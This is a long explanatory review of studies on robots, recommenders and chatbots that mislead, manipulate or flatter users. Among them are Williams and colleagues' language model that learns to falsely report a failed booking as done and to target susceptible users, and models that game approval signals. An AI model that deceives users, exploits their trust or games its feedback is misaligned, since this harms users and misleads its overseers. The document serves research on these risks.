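In a second task, misleading the human left both players better off. A robot and a simulated human pushed a table along a line towards a goal for ten seconds. Each was penalised if the table was not at rest at the goal when time ran out, and also for their own effort. In this task, θr and θh set how heavily effort counted for the robot and the human. On average θr was 5 and θh was 1, but the human initially estimated θr at about 0.1, and so expected the robot to push much harder than it would. After each step, the human compared the robot's force with the force they had predicted and adjusted the estimate to narrow the gap.

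The conservative and optimistic robots pushed the table towards the goal throughout. The robot that planned for a trusting human began by pulling the table away from the goal. This convinced the human that the robot cared little about the goal, so the human took over. This robot exerted more total force than the other two, but it had the lowest cost at every speed of learning that Losey and Sadigh tried. Its cost was lowest because the human stepped in early and the table ended up closest to the goal. The human's cost was also lower than with either of the other robots.

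The human probably gained because their first estimate was about fifty times too low. The pull moved that estimate towards the truth, though it misled the human about whether the robot was trying to get the table to the goal. Losey and Sadigh did not include a robot that told the human how much weight it gave to saving effort. Such a robot might have helped the human as much without first dragging the table backwards.

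Misleading people can also backfire on the robot. Losey and Sadigh tested a misleading robot with simulated humans who never changed their estimate, and with others who only expected the robot to repeat its latest action. It sometimes did worse than the conservative and optimistic robots because it spent effort on signals that the humans didn't interpret as intended. It did better when it assumed that people learn quickly, because it then sent fewer of these signals. So a robot that is unsure whether people trust it has a selfish reason to mislead them less.

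### The pendulum study

Losey and Sadigh tested the idea on ten volunteers aged 18 to 29. Each volunteer used a keyboard to move a simulated cart and keep a pole balanced on it, while a virtual robot also applied forces to the cart. Both were meant to keep the pole upright, but the robot's objective also included a reward for getting the human involved. The robot helped to balance the pole throughout five trials, and in the other five it tipped the pole over at the start of the task. Half of the volunteers worked with the misleading robot first.

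With the misleading robot, the volunteers controlled the cart for significantly more of the time, and the pole stayed upright for significantly less of it. In a survey with a seven-point scale, they agreed much less that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright (3.45, against 5.60 for the helpful robot), although it was. They also reported adapting more to its behaviour (5.1 against 3.75). But they were about as confident that they understood its goal (5.05 against 5.45, not a statistically significant difference) and did not notice that they were wrong about it.

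The study had only ten volunteers, and the researchers gave the robot a fixed rule inspired by the trusting model instead of having it plan its own strategy. The study therefore shows that people can react to such behaviour roughly as the model predicts, but not that a robot would discover that behaviour by planning. The volunteers' mistake was also natural, since a robot that knocks over a pole does not look as if its goal is to have the pole upright.

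Whether the extra effort counts as harm depends on the purpose of the task. Volunteers who only wanted the pole balanced were worse off. Losey and Sadigh are thinking of rehabilitation robots, which often help so much that patients do too little themselves. A patient might be glad afterwards that the robot had made them work.

### A robot that lowers trust on purpose

In the plate game, the robot misleads the human because their interests differ. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot may also manipulate someone whose goal it shares. They simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear. The gear is heavy and slow to put on, but going in without it risks injury. Both aim to finish quickly and keep the person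 unhurt.

With the researchers' chosen weights, the team's penalty for entering a site without gear is 110 if there is a threat and 6 if there is none. With gear, the penalty is 61 if there is a threat and 50 if there is none. The gear is therefore worth wearing if the probability of a threat is above about 47%.

Trust in this simulation is the probability that the person follows the robot's recommendation, calculated as α / (α + β). Each recommendation that proves right adds 10 to α, and each one that proves wrong adds 20 to β, because failures affect trust more than successes do. The researchers compared two models of what the person does when not following the recommendation. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on a less accurate report about the site. In the reverse psychology model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

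In the reverse psychology model, low trust is as useful to the robot as high trust. If trust is 0.2, the person does the opposite of the recommendation 80% of the time, so a robot that wants them to wear the gear should recommend leaving it off. The worst level for the robot is 0.5, where the person is equally likely to do either thing whatever it recommends. Wrong recommendations move trust away from 0.5 faster than correct ones. If α and β are both 50, a correct recommendation raises trust from 0.50 to about 0.55, while a wrong one lowers it to about 0.42. Around that level, the robot's best plan is therefore to give bad advice until the person reliably distrusts it, then steer them by recommending the opposite of what it wants. Here the robot exploits distrust, but as in the plate game, it plans by treating the person's opinion of it as something to adjust.

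The strategy worked, at least in the simulation. When the person started with a trust of 0.33 and the robot's sensors were accurate, trust fell to 0.22 by the last site, and the team's average total cost was 768. Teams that started with a trust of 0.67 did slightly worse, with an average total cost of 798.

Under the disuse model, the robot did not manipulate the person. The person ignores recommendations they don't believe, so the robot can influence them only if they trust it. It also had an honest reason to gain their trust, because its sensors were better than the report. When Guo and colleagues instead had the robot treat the report as the truth, it did better if the person trusted it less and used their own judgement.

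To discourage the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus to the robot's reward at each site *k*:

new reward = mission reward + λ(*k*) if the recommendation proves right, and
new reward = mission reward if it proves wrong,

with λ(*k*) = 80 / (1 + *e*^(0.5*k*)). The bonus is worth about 30 at the first site and 6 at the fifth, but less than 0.05 at the last. Early on, it makes the robot prefer advice that builds trust, and later the mission counts for almost everything.

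When trust started high, the correction barely changed the average total cost, which went from 798 to 801, and final trust rose from 0.60 to 0.63. When trust started low, the average total cost rose from 768 to 833 because the robot had given up a strategy that worked, but final trust was 0.35 instead of 0.22. The correction did not remove all of the manipulation. At the last site, the bonus is tiny and there is no later site where trust could help, so the robot still recommends the opposite of the action it is trying to bring about if the person distrusts it.

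Guo and colleagues also simulated a robot that wrongly expects a distrustful person to do the opposite of what it recommends, when the person simply ignores it. The cost is 809, compared with 711 for a robot that expects the right behaviour, and the bonus reduces the 809 to 763. This may be the better argument for the bonus, because Guo and colleagues tested no real people, and the evidence they cite for reverse psychology comes from dealings between humans. Someone who did the opposite of what an adviser recommended would have a negative weight of advice. The average in the investment experiments was 0.43, which gives no sign that such people are common, though an average can hide a few of them.

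In Guo and colleagues' simulation, the bonus could reward accurate advice and growing trust at the same time because only accuracy raises trust in their model. Outside the simulation, people also come to trust an adviser who agrees with them or sounds confident, so a bonus for trust itself could encourage flattery.

### Honest advice as an investment

The robot's behaviour at the last site has a counterpart in economics, where theorists have long studied when an adviser with a reputation to lose will stay honest. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives they don't know. The adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Honestly Dishonest*, describe the adviser in this model as either a friend,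 whose preferences match the person's, or an enemy, whose preferences are opposed. The adviser and the person interact for a limited number of rounds.

An enemy robot that lies at the first opportunity reveals itself as an enemy. It may do better to tell the truth until the user takes it for a friend, and then lie when it gains most from lying. Sobel calls this cashing in on a reputation. The best time to lie is when the user faces a decision with unusually high stakes, since the robot loses little by telling the truth about small matters. Until then, friendly and enemy robots both give good advice, so a good record is weaker evidence of good intentions than it seems.

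The following illustration uses invented numbers. An adviser with a conflict of interest earns 1 for every round in which it advises the user honestly. If it betrays the user, it earns 3 in that round, but the user finds out and never follows its advice again. After each round there is a probability *p* that the user needs advice another time. An adviser that always stays honest earns on average

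1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 / (1 − *p*),

while one that betrays the user straight away earns 3. The two amounts are equal when *p* is 2/3, so betrayal pays if the chance of another round is below 2/3, and honesty pays if it is above. A robot that gives directions to travellers it will never meet again has almost nothing to lose.

If *p* is 0.9, honesty is worth 10 on average and betrayal only 3, so the adviser is truthful in ordinary rounds. Then a decision comes up that matters five times as much as usual, perhaps a pension after years of small purchases. Honest advice on it earns 5, plus an average of 9 from all later rounds, for a total of 14. Betrayal earns 15, so an adviser that has been honest in every previous round now does better by lying.

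All of this assumes that the user finds out. If they never do, the adviser can earn 3 in every round instead of 1, and betrayal always pays, however long the relationship lasts. If the user discovers each betrayal with probability *q*, betrayal pays as long as

*q* < 2(1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *p* at 0.9, users would have to discover at least 22% of betrayals to keep the adviser honest. That may be hard for users who never see the options the adviser left out.

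An adviser has more reason to be honest if other users find out when it misleads someone. In an example from Best and Quigley, a construction firm reports to a series of mayors on whether its projects would benefit the city. Only one project in three would, but the firm earns the same from every project that a mayor approves. Each mayor serves a single term, so none can punish the firm later, but each can see all the earlier reports and how the approved projects turned out. If one lie would make every later mayor ignore the firm, the firm does better by being honest as long as it values a gain next term at more than three quarters of the same gain today. An adviser that speaks to each user privately leaves no such public record.

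*Leveraging Fee-Based, Imperfect Advisors in Human-Agent Games of Trust* (Buntain, Azaria and Kraus, 2014) suggests that a shared record can help even if some advisers are corrupt. In its experiment, participants decided how much of $10 to give a partner, who received three times that amount and chose how much to return. Participants could pay for recommendations from automated advisers that had observed the partner's previous behaviour, but in some games partners could bribe the advisers to recommend investing regardless. In single-round games with 418 participants, the advice did not help investors. In games of several rounds with 147 participants, who met a new partner each time, partners returned a significantly larger share when there were advisers, whether or not bribery was possible.

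### Route advice with a second objective

Sobel's theory concerns advisers and users who calculate well. In *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, Azaria, Rabinovich and colleagues (2012) tested how a computer with its own objective should advise ordinary people. Each of the 375 participants, recruited online, made 25 choices among four routes to work. Traffic changed from day to day. Participants earned more for quicker journeys, while the computer's objective was to minimize fuel use. It had the travel time and fuel consumption of every route, and in most groups it recommended a route before each choice.

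The researchers varied how much weight the computer gave to fuel relative to the driver's time. In two groups, they calculated the weight that would save the most fuel in the long run, given how people respond to advice. The first calculation assumed that drivers mostly repeat whatever has worked best so far. The second used a model in which drivers care much more about their latest trips than about earlier ones. Of the four models the researchers had fitted to earlier participants' choices, this one predicted those choices best.

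| Advice | Weight on fuel | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Fastest route | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| Mixed, first calculation | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| Mixed, second calculation | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
| Lowest fuel use | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |

Openly selfish advice was a poor strategy. Drivers followed it less than a third of the time, and the computer saved less fuel than with either mixed strategy. The first mixed strategy gave drivers journeys as short as those of drivers who were always told the fastest route. The second saved the most fuel, but its drivers got to work no faster than those who received no advice, and about eight minutes later than they would have with advice that put them first. They still followed its advice about half the time. After each trip, they learned how long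 their own route had taken, but not how long the other routes would have taken.

Azaria and colleagues give an example from the second mixed strategy in which the computer seems to act like Sobel's enemy. One day it passed over a route that would have used 3 litres but taken the driver 43 minutes, and recommended one that used 4.19 litres and took 18 minutes. The driver followed the advice. In the next round it recommended a route that used 1.6 litres but took a relatively long 31 minutes, and the driver followed that too. But the computer had not planned this sequence for that driver. It did not use its history with them and applied the same fixed formula every day, which produced both the good advice and the advice that slowed the driver down.

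When the researchers tested both strategies on new people and new road conditions, the second used only 3% to 5% less fuel than the first, down from 12%. They expect the best weights to shift towards the driver in a longer relationship, just as a higher chance of another round makes honesty more valuable in the illustration.

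## How can a system learn to exploit trust when nobody tells it to?

Losey and Sadigh gave their robot a model of the human, which it used to calculate when a misleading action would be to its advantage. Developers of commercial advice systems rarely build in such a model. Instead, they use reinforcement learning to train the system on users' reactions, rewarding it for a click, a sale, a thumbs-up or another day of use. Each round of training changes the system's suggestions, and it then learns from users' reactions to the new ones.

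Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people look at a flight on a travel website. If the assistant shows only the fare, 10 of them book, and each saves £20 compared with the flight they would otherwise have taken. If it adds a false warning that the fare is about to rise, 15 book, but the five extra customers would have found a flight £30 cheaper if they had kept looking. If training gives the assistant a reward of 1 per booking, the warning raises its total from 10 to 15, so training favours the warning even though the customers' combined gain falls from £200 to £50.

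Training can reinforce the warning even if the assistant produces it only occasionally, by chance. The developer could subtract refunds from the reward, but people who overpaid may never hear about the cheaper flight. The same training can also improve advice. If more people book when the assistant lists the baggage fees, it will learn to list them.

### Learning people's weaknesses from an imitation

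Learning by trial and error can take hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than volunteers would sit through. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, solved this problem by training a system against an imitation of people. To build the imitation, they used records of people doing a task to train a neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system against it, rewarding the second system when the imitation behaved as they wanted. Finally, they tested the second system on new people recruited online. They chose the goal for each task but did not tell the system how to reach it.

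In the simplest task, people chose 100 times between two squares. After each choice, they saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People chose the target square 70% of the time.

In simulations against the imitation, the system put rewards on the target square when the imitation was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the imitation was unlikely to notice them. When the imitated player tended to alternate between squares, the system rewarded the other square just after the player had tried it and was about to switch back. These tactics were specific to human habits. Against a standard learning algorithm, the system trained on the human imitation got the target chosen only 55%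 of the time, compared with 73% for a system trained against that algorithm.

The second task tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 quick trials. The system could only change the order of the symbols and received no information about the individual player. It placed more rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but kept them spread out enough that people did not become alert. The average number of errors rose 23%, from 9.5 with a random order to 11.7.

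The third task was an investment game like the one Buntain and colleagues used, in which the partner receives three times the investment and chooses how much to return. People played ten rounds with the same partner and could invest up to 20 units in each. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one partner to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

| Task | People whose choices trained the imitation | People tested | Result |
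|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target, against an expected 50% |
| Holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 |
| Investing, exploitative partner | 232 | 209 | Partner earned more than a random or fair one |
| Investing, fair partner | 232 | 155 | Smaller earnings gap than with a random or exploitative partner |

The exploitative partner began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, the partner returned up to 75% of the tripled amount. People tended to invest more after a large repayment. The enemy in Sobel's theory behaves the same way, but this partner learned the strategy through training.

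The fair partner also used generosity to increase low investments. If someone invested 10 units, the partner received 30 and could return about a third, leaving each player with roughly 20. If someone invested fewer than 5, no repayment could make the earnings equal. A cautious investor therefore couldn't tell much about a partner's goal from its early generosity.

The researchers tested these strategies on real people, so the results do not depend on the imitation being accurate. People were somewhat harder to steer than the imitation, which chose the target square 76% of the time. But only cents were at stake, and the systems influenced people through payments and the order of symbols, without giving any advice.

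### Explanations that steer the decision

Li and Yin (2024) applied a similar method to advice in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and gave a common type of explanation, scores showing how much each piece of information had supposedly contributed to the recommendation.

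The researchers trained a model on the decisions of 272 people to predict how someone would respond to a given recommendation and explanation. They then used it to search for scores that would make a chosen decision more likely. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it on balance. The search did not require access to the AI system that made the recommendation.

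In one version, the altered explanations were meant to lead participants to discriminatory decisions, such as predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. Across the four tasks, 310 people saw altered explanations and 603 saw standard ones. In the income and reoffending tasks, the altered explanations made false positives, such as predicting that someone would reoffend who did not, significantly more unequal between groups. They also made participants' failures to spot biased texts more unequal. The other five comparisons showed no clear effect.

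Participants rated the altered explanations as no less useful or transparent than the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one type of explanation, so the ratings do not show whether people would notice a difference if they saw both.

The same method could also help people. When the researchers chose decisions by combining the AI's prediction with people's independent judgements, the altered explanations made participants significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. In the toxicity task, participants were already right more than 80% of the time with standard explanations. But even the helpful explanations misrepresented the AI's reasons, which could count as process harm by Akbulut and colleagues' definition, despite the better outcome.

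*Position* (2025) argues that researchers testing AI-assisted decisions against attacks must take human behaviour into account. It presents another way to exploit users' responses, an attack based on timing, so the order in which users see good and bad recommendations may matter as well as how each one is explained.

### Language models trained for approval

In the experiments on choices and explanations, researchers specified the behaviour they wanted from people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a system is trained only to get good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to give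 more answers like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, then collected new conversations.

Researchers trained a model in four settings where they expected harmful answers to earn users' approval. In one, a user asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool, and they tended to give a bad rating when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted it to. In the other two settings, it learned to encourage harmful actions users were considering and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

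The researchers then changed the setup so that only some of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It could tell them apart because each conversation included background information about the user. The result held even when this information did not describe the user as gullible.

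A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of sensible advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90%. Suppose the other users approve of sensible advice 70% of the time and harmful encouragement 10%.

| How the model answers | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 69.2% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
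| Harmful encouragement for susceptible users only | 70.4% |

A model that cannot tell users apart earns far more approval by being sensible with everyone, but once it can tell them apart, it earns slightly more by harming the susceptible 2%. The company would see average approval rise by about one percentage point, which would look like a small improvement. Standard tests might not reveal the problem either. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on tests of flattery and toxicity than before training.

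When the researchers let a trained model write down its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Such reasoning does not necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, but someone who searched it for a plan to harm the user would usually find none.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. In one setting, users who took a harmful action always had a good experience and tended to rate the model better afterwards. The experiment shows that such feedback can teach a model to target people, but not how many real users give it or whether a model could pick it out among millions of more ordinary ratings. Extra safety training and filtering of the conversations helped only partly.

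### What happened with real users

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its model GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with or please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of reward in training. It thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged focusing too much on short-term feedback.

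Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because automated tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The update included several changes, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed. It does show that users can approve of a model in a trial even though its behaviour turns out to be harmful enough for the company to withdraw it.

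A live experiment at Meta gives clearer evidence about the reward itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on heart reactions, which users gave to about one in a thousand messages. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They built a model to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that prediction. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

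| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye as a shortcut to getting hearts, though nobody had asked it to. It sometimes did this when the user had only just said hello. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so on its own it offered little protection against cheerful but wrong answers.

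The 28% increase amounted to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, but this weak signal still changed the chatbot's behaviour. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an adviser that puts approval first could do more damage than one that says goodbye too often.

These cases support one part of Williams and colleagues' warning, that feedback from real users can reward behaviour developers do not want. Neither company reported that its model had learned to single out susceptible users, a behaviour so far seen only in simulation.

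*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how training from human preferences can make a model endorse users' false beliefs. One of the methods it covers is to draw several candidate answers and return the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose a tenth of a model's candidate answers endorse the user's false belief, and these always score highest. If the system draws *N* answers independently, the chance that it returns a false endorsement is

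1 − 0.9^*N*.

The chance of a false endorsement is 10% with one candidate answer, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen. The model is the same in each case, but the flaw in the reward matters more when there are more answers to choose from. If correct answers always scored higher, drawing more candidates would almost eliminate false endorsements.

Users who know about sycophancy can still be misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated people who reasoned perfectly about probabilities and suspected their chatbot was sycophantic, but didn't know how much. They quickly noticed extreme sycophancy and became sceptical. A moderately sycophantic chatbot could still make them increasingly confident in false beliefs, much as the robot in the plate game could mislead a rational human. These users were simulated too, and real people may stop trusting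 a chatbot sooner or trust it for longer.

Developers should still pay attention to what users tell them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed specific problems in their answers significantly more often when they could see users' feedback. Language models acting as judges often failed to recognise these corrections and preferred worse answers. In these tests, the models used the feedback to identify what to fix. Training a model to earn good feedback is riskier, because the model can then improve its score without fixing anything.

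### Recommender systems that change what people want

Flattery works by giving people what they already like. A recommender system, which selects posts, videos or products for users, could also increase engagement by changing what they like. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system that maximises engagement over many steps has an incentive to shift users towards those tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this process in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each simulated user chose one item from each of a series of lists. Users valued an item more the better it matched their current preferences, which gradually moved towards what they expected the recommender to offer. The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable and therefore easier to serve.

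A recommender trained on long-term engagement scored a total of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But when the same choices were judged by users' initial preferences, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. Users seemed more satisfied because their preferences had shifted to fit the recommendations.

People's tastes also change without manipulation, so their initial preferences are an imperfect standard. The researchers also estimated how preferences would have developed if users had received random recommendations. By that standard, the long-term recommender scored −1.09 and the short-term one 2.01, the same ranking as before. The researchers had deliberately chosen a setup in which a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they note that this won't happen in every real setting.

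In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested a political version. Their recommender offered each simulated user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user had a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each post from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking posts from their own side, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies of political polarisation but describe it as a great simplification.

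The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. It first tried out different posts to identify the user's politics. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. In the second half, it mainly showed posts from the user's own side. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, but gave centrists what they already preferred because it could not polarise them.

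Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing posts would earn an average of 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if their preferences stayed the same. If it takes *k* right-wing posts to raise their click rate to 75%, the polarising strategy earns at least

0.1 × *k* + 0.75 × (30 − *k*)

clicks, ignoring the posts needed to identify their politics. This exceeds 12 as long as *k* is no more than 16. With only five posts in total, *k* could be no more than 2. A longer relationship therefore gives this recommender more reason to manipulate the user, because it has more time to profit from the change. In the earlier examples of advisers with a reputation, a longer relationship encouraged honesty because a user who discovered a betrayal could stop listening. The simulated users here never leave.

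Manipulation wasn't necessary for a high reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a simple rule that picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then kept to whichever had received the most clicks per post. The simple rule earned a similar total reward, although some of its random choices will have polarised users by accident. Yet when the researchers repeated the training, the recommender kept learning the manipulative strategy. A company could therefore end up with a manipulative system even if a safer one would have been almost as profitable.

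Both simulations assume that recommendations change users in a particular way. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) questions the common assumption that people consume and are influenced by everything a system recommends. It cites surveys in which users said they chose strategically what to consume, and it models people who consume less when their opinions drift. If people can return to their earlier preferences this way, a recommender gains less by shifting them.

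Evidence from real platforms is mixed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Nature Asia reports that the study had 4,965 participants and that the effects persisted after people returned to a chronological feed. But in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found little polarisation from brief exposure to slanted recommendations on YouTube.

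The experiment on X shows that a feed can change opinions and increase engagement at the same time, but not that the algorithm learned to change opinions because that made users easier to engage. Just promoting posts that attract clicks could increase engagement and change opinions as a side effect.

Engagement can also rise because the system has learned more about what users already wanted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed people more of one type of content. The recommender learned from their responses, and the changes to their feeds outlasted the campaign and increased engagement. Before the campaign, a system that underestimated someone's interest in this content would rarely have shown it to them, so it would have had little data to correct its estimate. A platform cannot tell from rising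 engagement alone whether the system has corrected such an error or the user's preferences have shifted. It would also need an estimate of what each user wanted before the recommendations changed.

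## Can a biased chatbot make people buy or invest worse?

A company can steer its customers by instructing a chatbot to promote a certain product, without training it on their reactions. Two large experiments published in 2026 tested how well this works, one with investment funds and one with e-books. In both, the chatbot moved many people towards the product it promoted, but only the investment experiment clearly left some of them with a worse option.

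### Two funds with one right answer

Greubel and colleagues ran the investment experiment online in April and May 2026. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 were investors and the rest played advisers or banks. Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first chose an amount between 15 and 100 units to invest in every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They then chose between the two funds. In each period, the index that both funds followed had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%.

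Fund A charged a commission of 2 units and a final fee of 9%, and Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Suppose an investor pays in 40 units per period. Multiplying the two parts of the payout formula that depend on the fees gives

Fund A: (40 − 2) × 0.91 = 34.6

Fund B: (40 − 6) × 0.97 = 33.0

The growth factor *G*, which is the same for both funds, turns these numbers into final payouts. It is the sum of the growth of all six payments, the first of which goes through six index movements and the last through only one. If the index rises every time, *G* is 1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3⁶ = 16.6, so Fund A pays 573 units and Fund B pays 547. If the index falls every time, *G* is 4.2, and the payouts are 146 and 139. Otherwise, *G* lies between these values, and Fund A pays 4.9% more in every case.

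Fund B was the better choice only for people who invested 67 units or more, so investors couldn't tell which fund was better for them from the fees alone. Without advice, 64% chose the fund that was better for them. Part of this was luck, because most people chose Fund B whether or not it suited them. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose it, but so did 72% of those who invested less. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people may have simply picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which resembles the headline charge of a real fund.

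### How far the chatbot moved investors

Three hundred investors decided without advice. Another 600 chatted with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which had access to the fees and how much they had invested. The chatbot promoted the better fund to about half of these 600, chosen at random, and the worse fund to the rest.

The chatbot's instructions contained no sales arguments. It had to answer in at most three short sentences, subtly steer people who asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never admit that it was committed to a fund. It could do only simple calculations, and only if an investor explicitly asked for one. A calculation could have exposed the bad advice, but investors most often sent just one message.

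A further 600 investors used the same chatbot, but learned that their bank provided it and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Another 600 consulted a human adviser, a fellow participant who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. A final 200 consulted people who said they worked as financial advisers, on the same terms. Investors with a human adviser also knew about the bonus, but nobody told them or the bank's customers how large it was or which fund triggered it.

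The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

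Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. The researchers ran the conditions on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region of origin. Adjusting for such differences hardly changed the effects.

Bad advice also misled people who would probably have chosen well alone. Of those who had invested at least 67 units, only 48% chose correctly when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse fund, compared with 88% without advice. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy alone protects people. But most investors preferred Fund B anyway, so the 88% does not show that these people understood the fees. The chatbot may have persuaded many of them to abandon a rule of thumb that happened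 to be right.

The researchers also tested investors' financial literacy more directly, with four standard questions about interest, inflation and shares. Among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each additional correct answer was associated with about 5 percentage points more correct choices. So literacy seems to help, but even the difference between answering none and all four correctly would be smaller than the chatbot's effect.

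Investors showed little sign of noticing bad advice. They rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 on average when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

### Why knowing about the bonus did not help

Greubel and colleagues expected disclosure of a provider's financial interest to make investors more sceptical of its chatbot. But when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of correct choices was only 0.8 percentage points higher with disclosure than without. Given the group sizes, the true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of about 7 points to an increase of about 9, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from disclosure but not a modest one.

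The disclosure was also rather vague. Investors knew that their choice affected the bank's bonus, but as far as they knew, the bank might have gained from the fund that was better for them. If they asked the chatbot about the bonus, it was instructed to say that it had no information about the exact amount or structure. Investors who became suspicious still had to work out which fund was better, and more than a third of people without advice got this wrong.

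Another possible explanation is that some investors followed the recommendation partly out of kindness, because they guessed that it would earn a real participant a bonus. This could have offset other investors' suspicion. The researchers did not test for this, and customers are unlikely to feel the same kindness toward a real bank.

### Human advisers and the persuasiveness scores

The lay advisers also steered investors in both directions, but less strongly. When they promoted the worse fund, 49% of investors still chose correctly, compared with 35% of those who used the bank's chatbot. The difference may simply be because untrained people are poor at selling funds, so Greubel and colleagues added the professionals.

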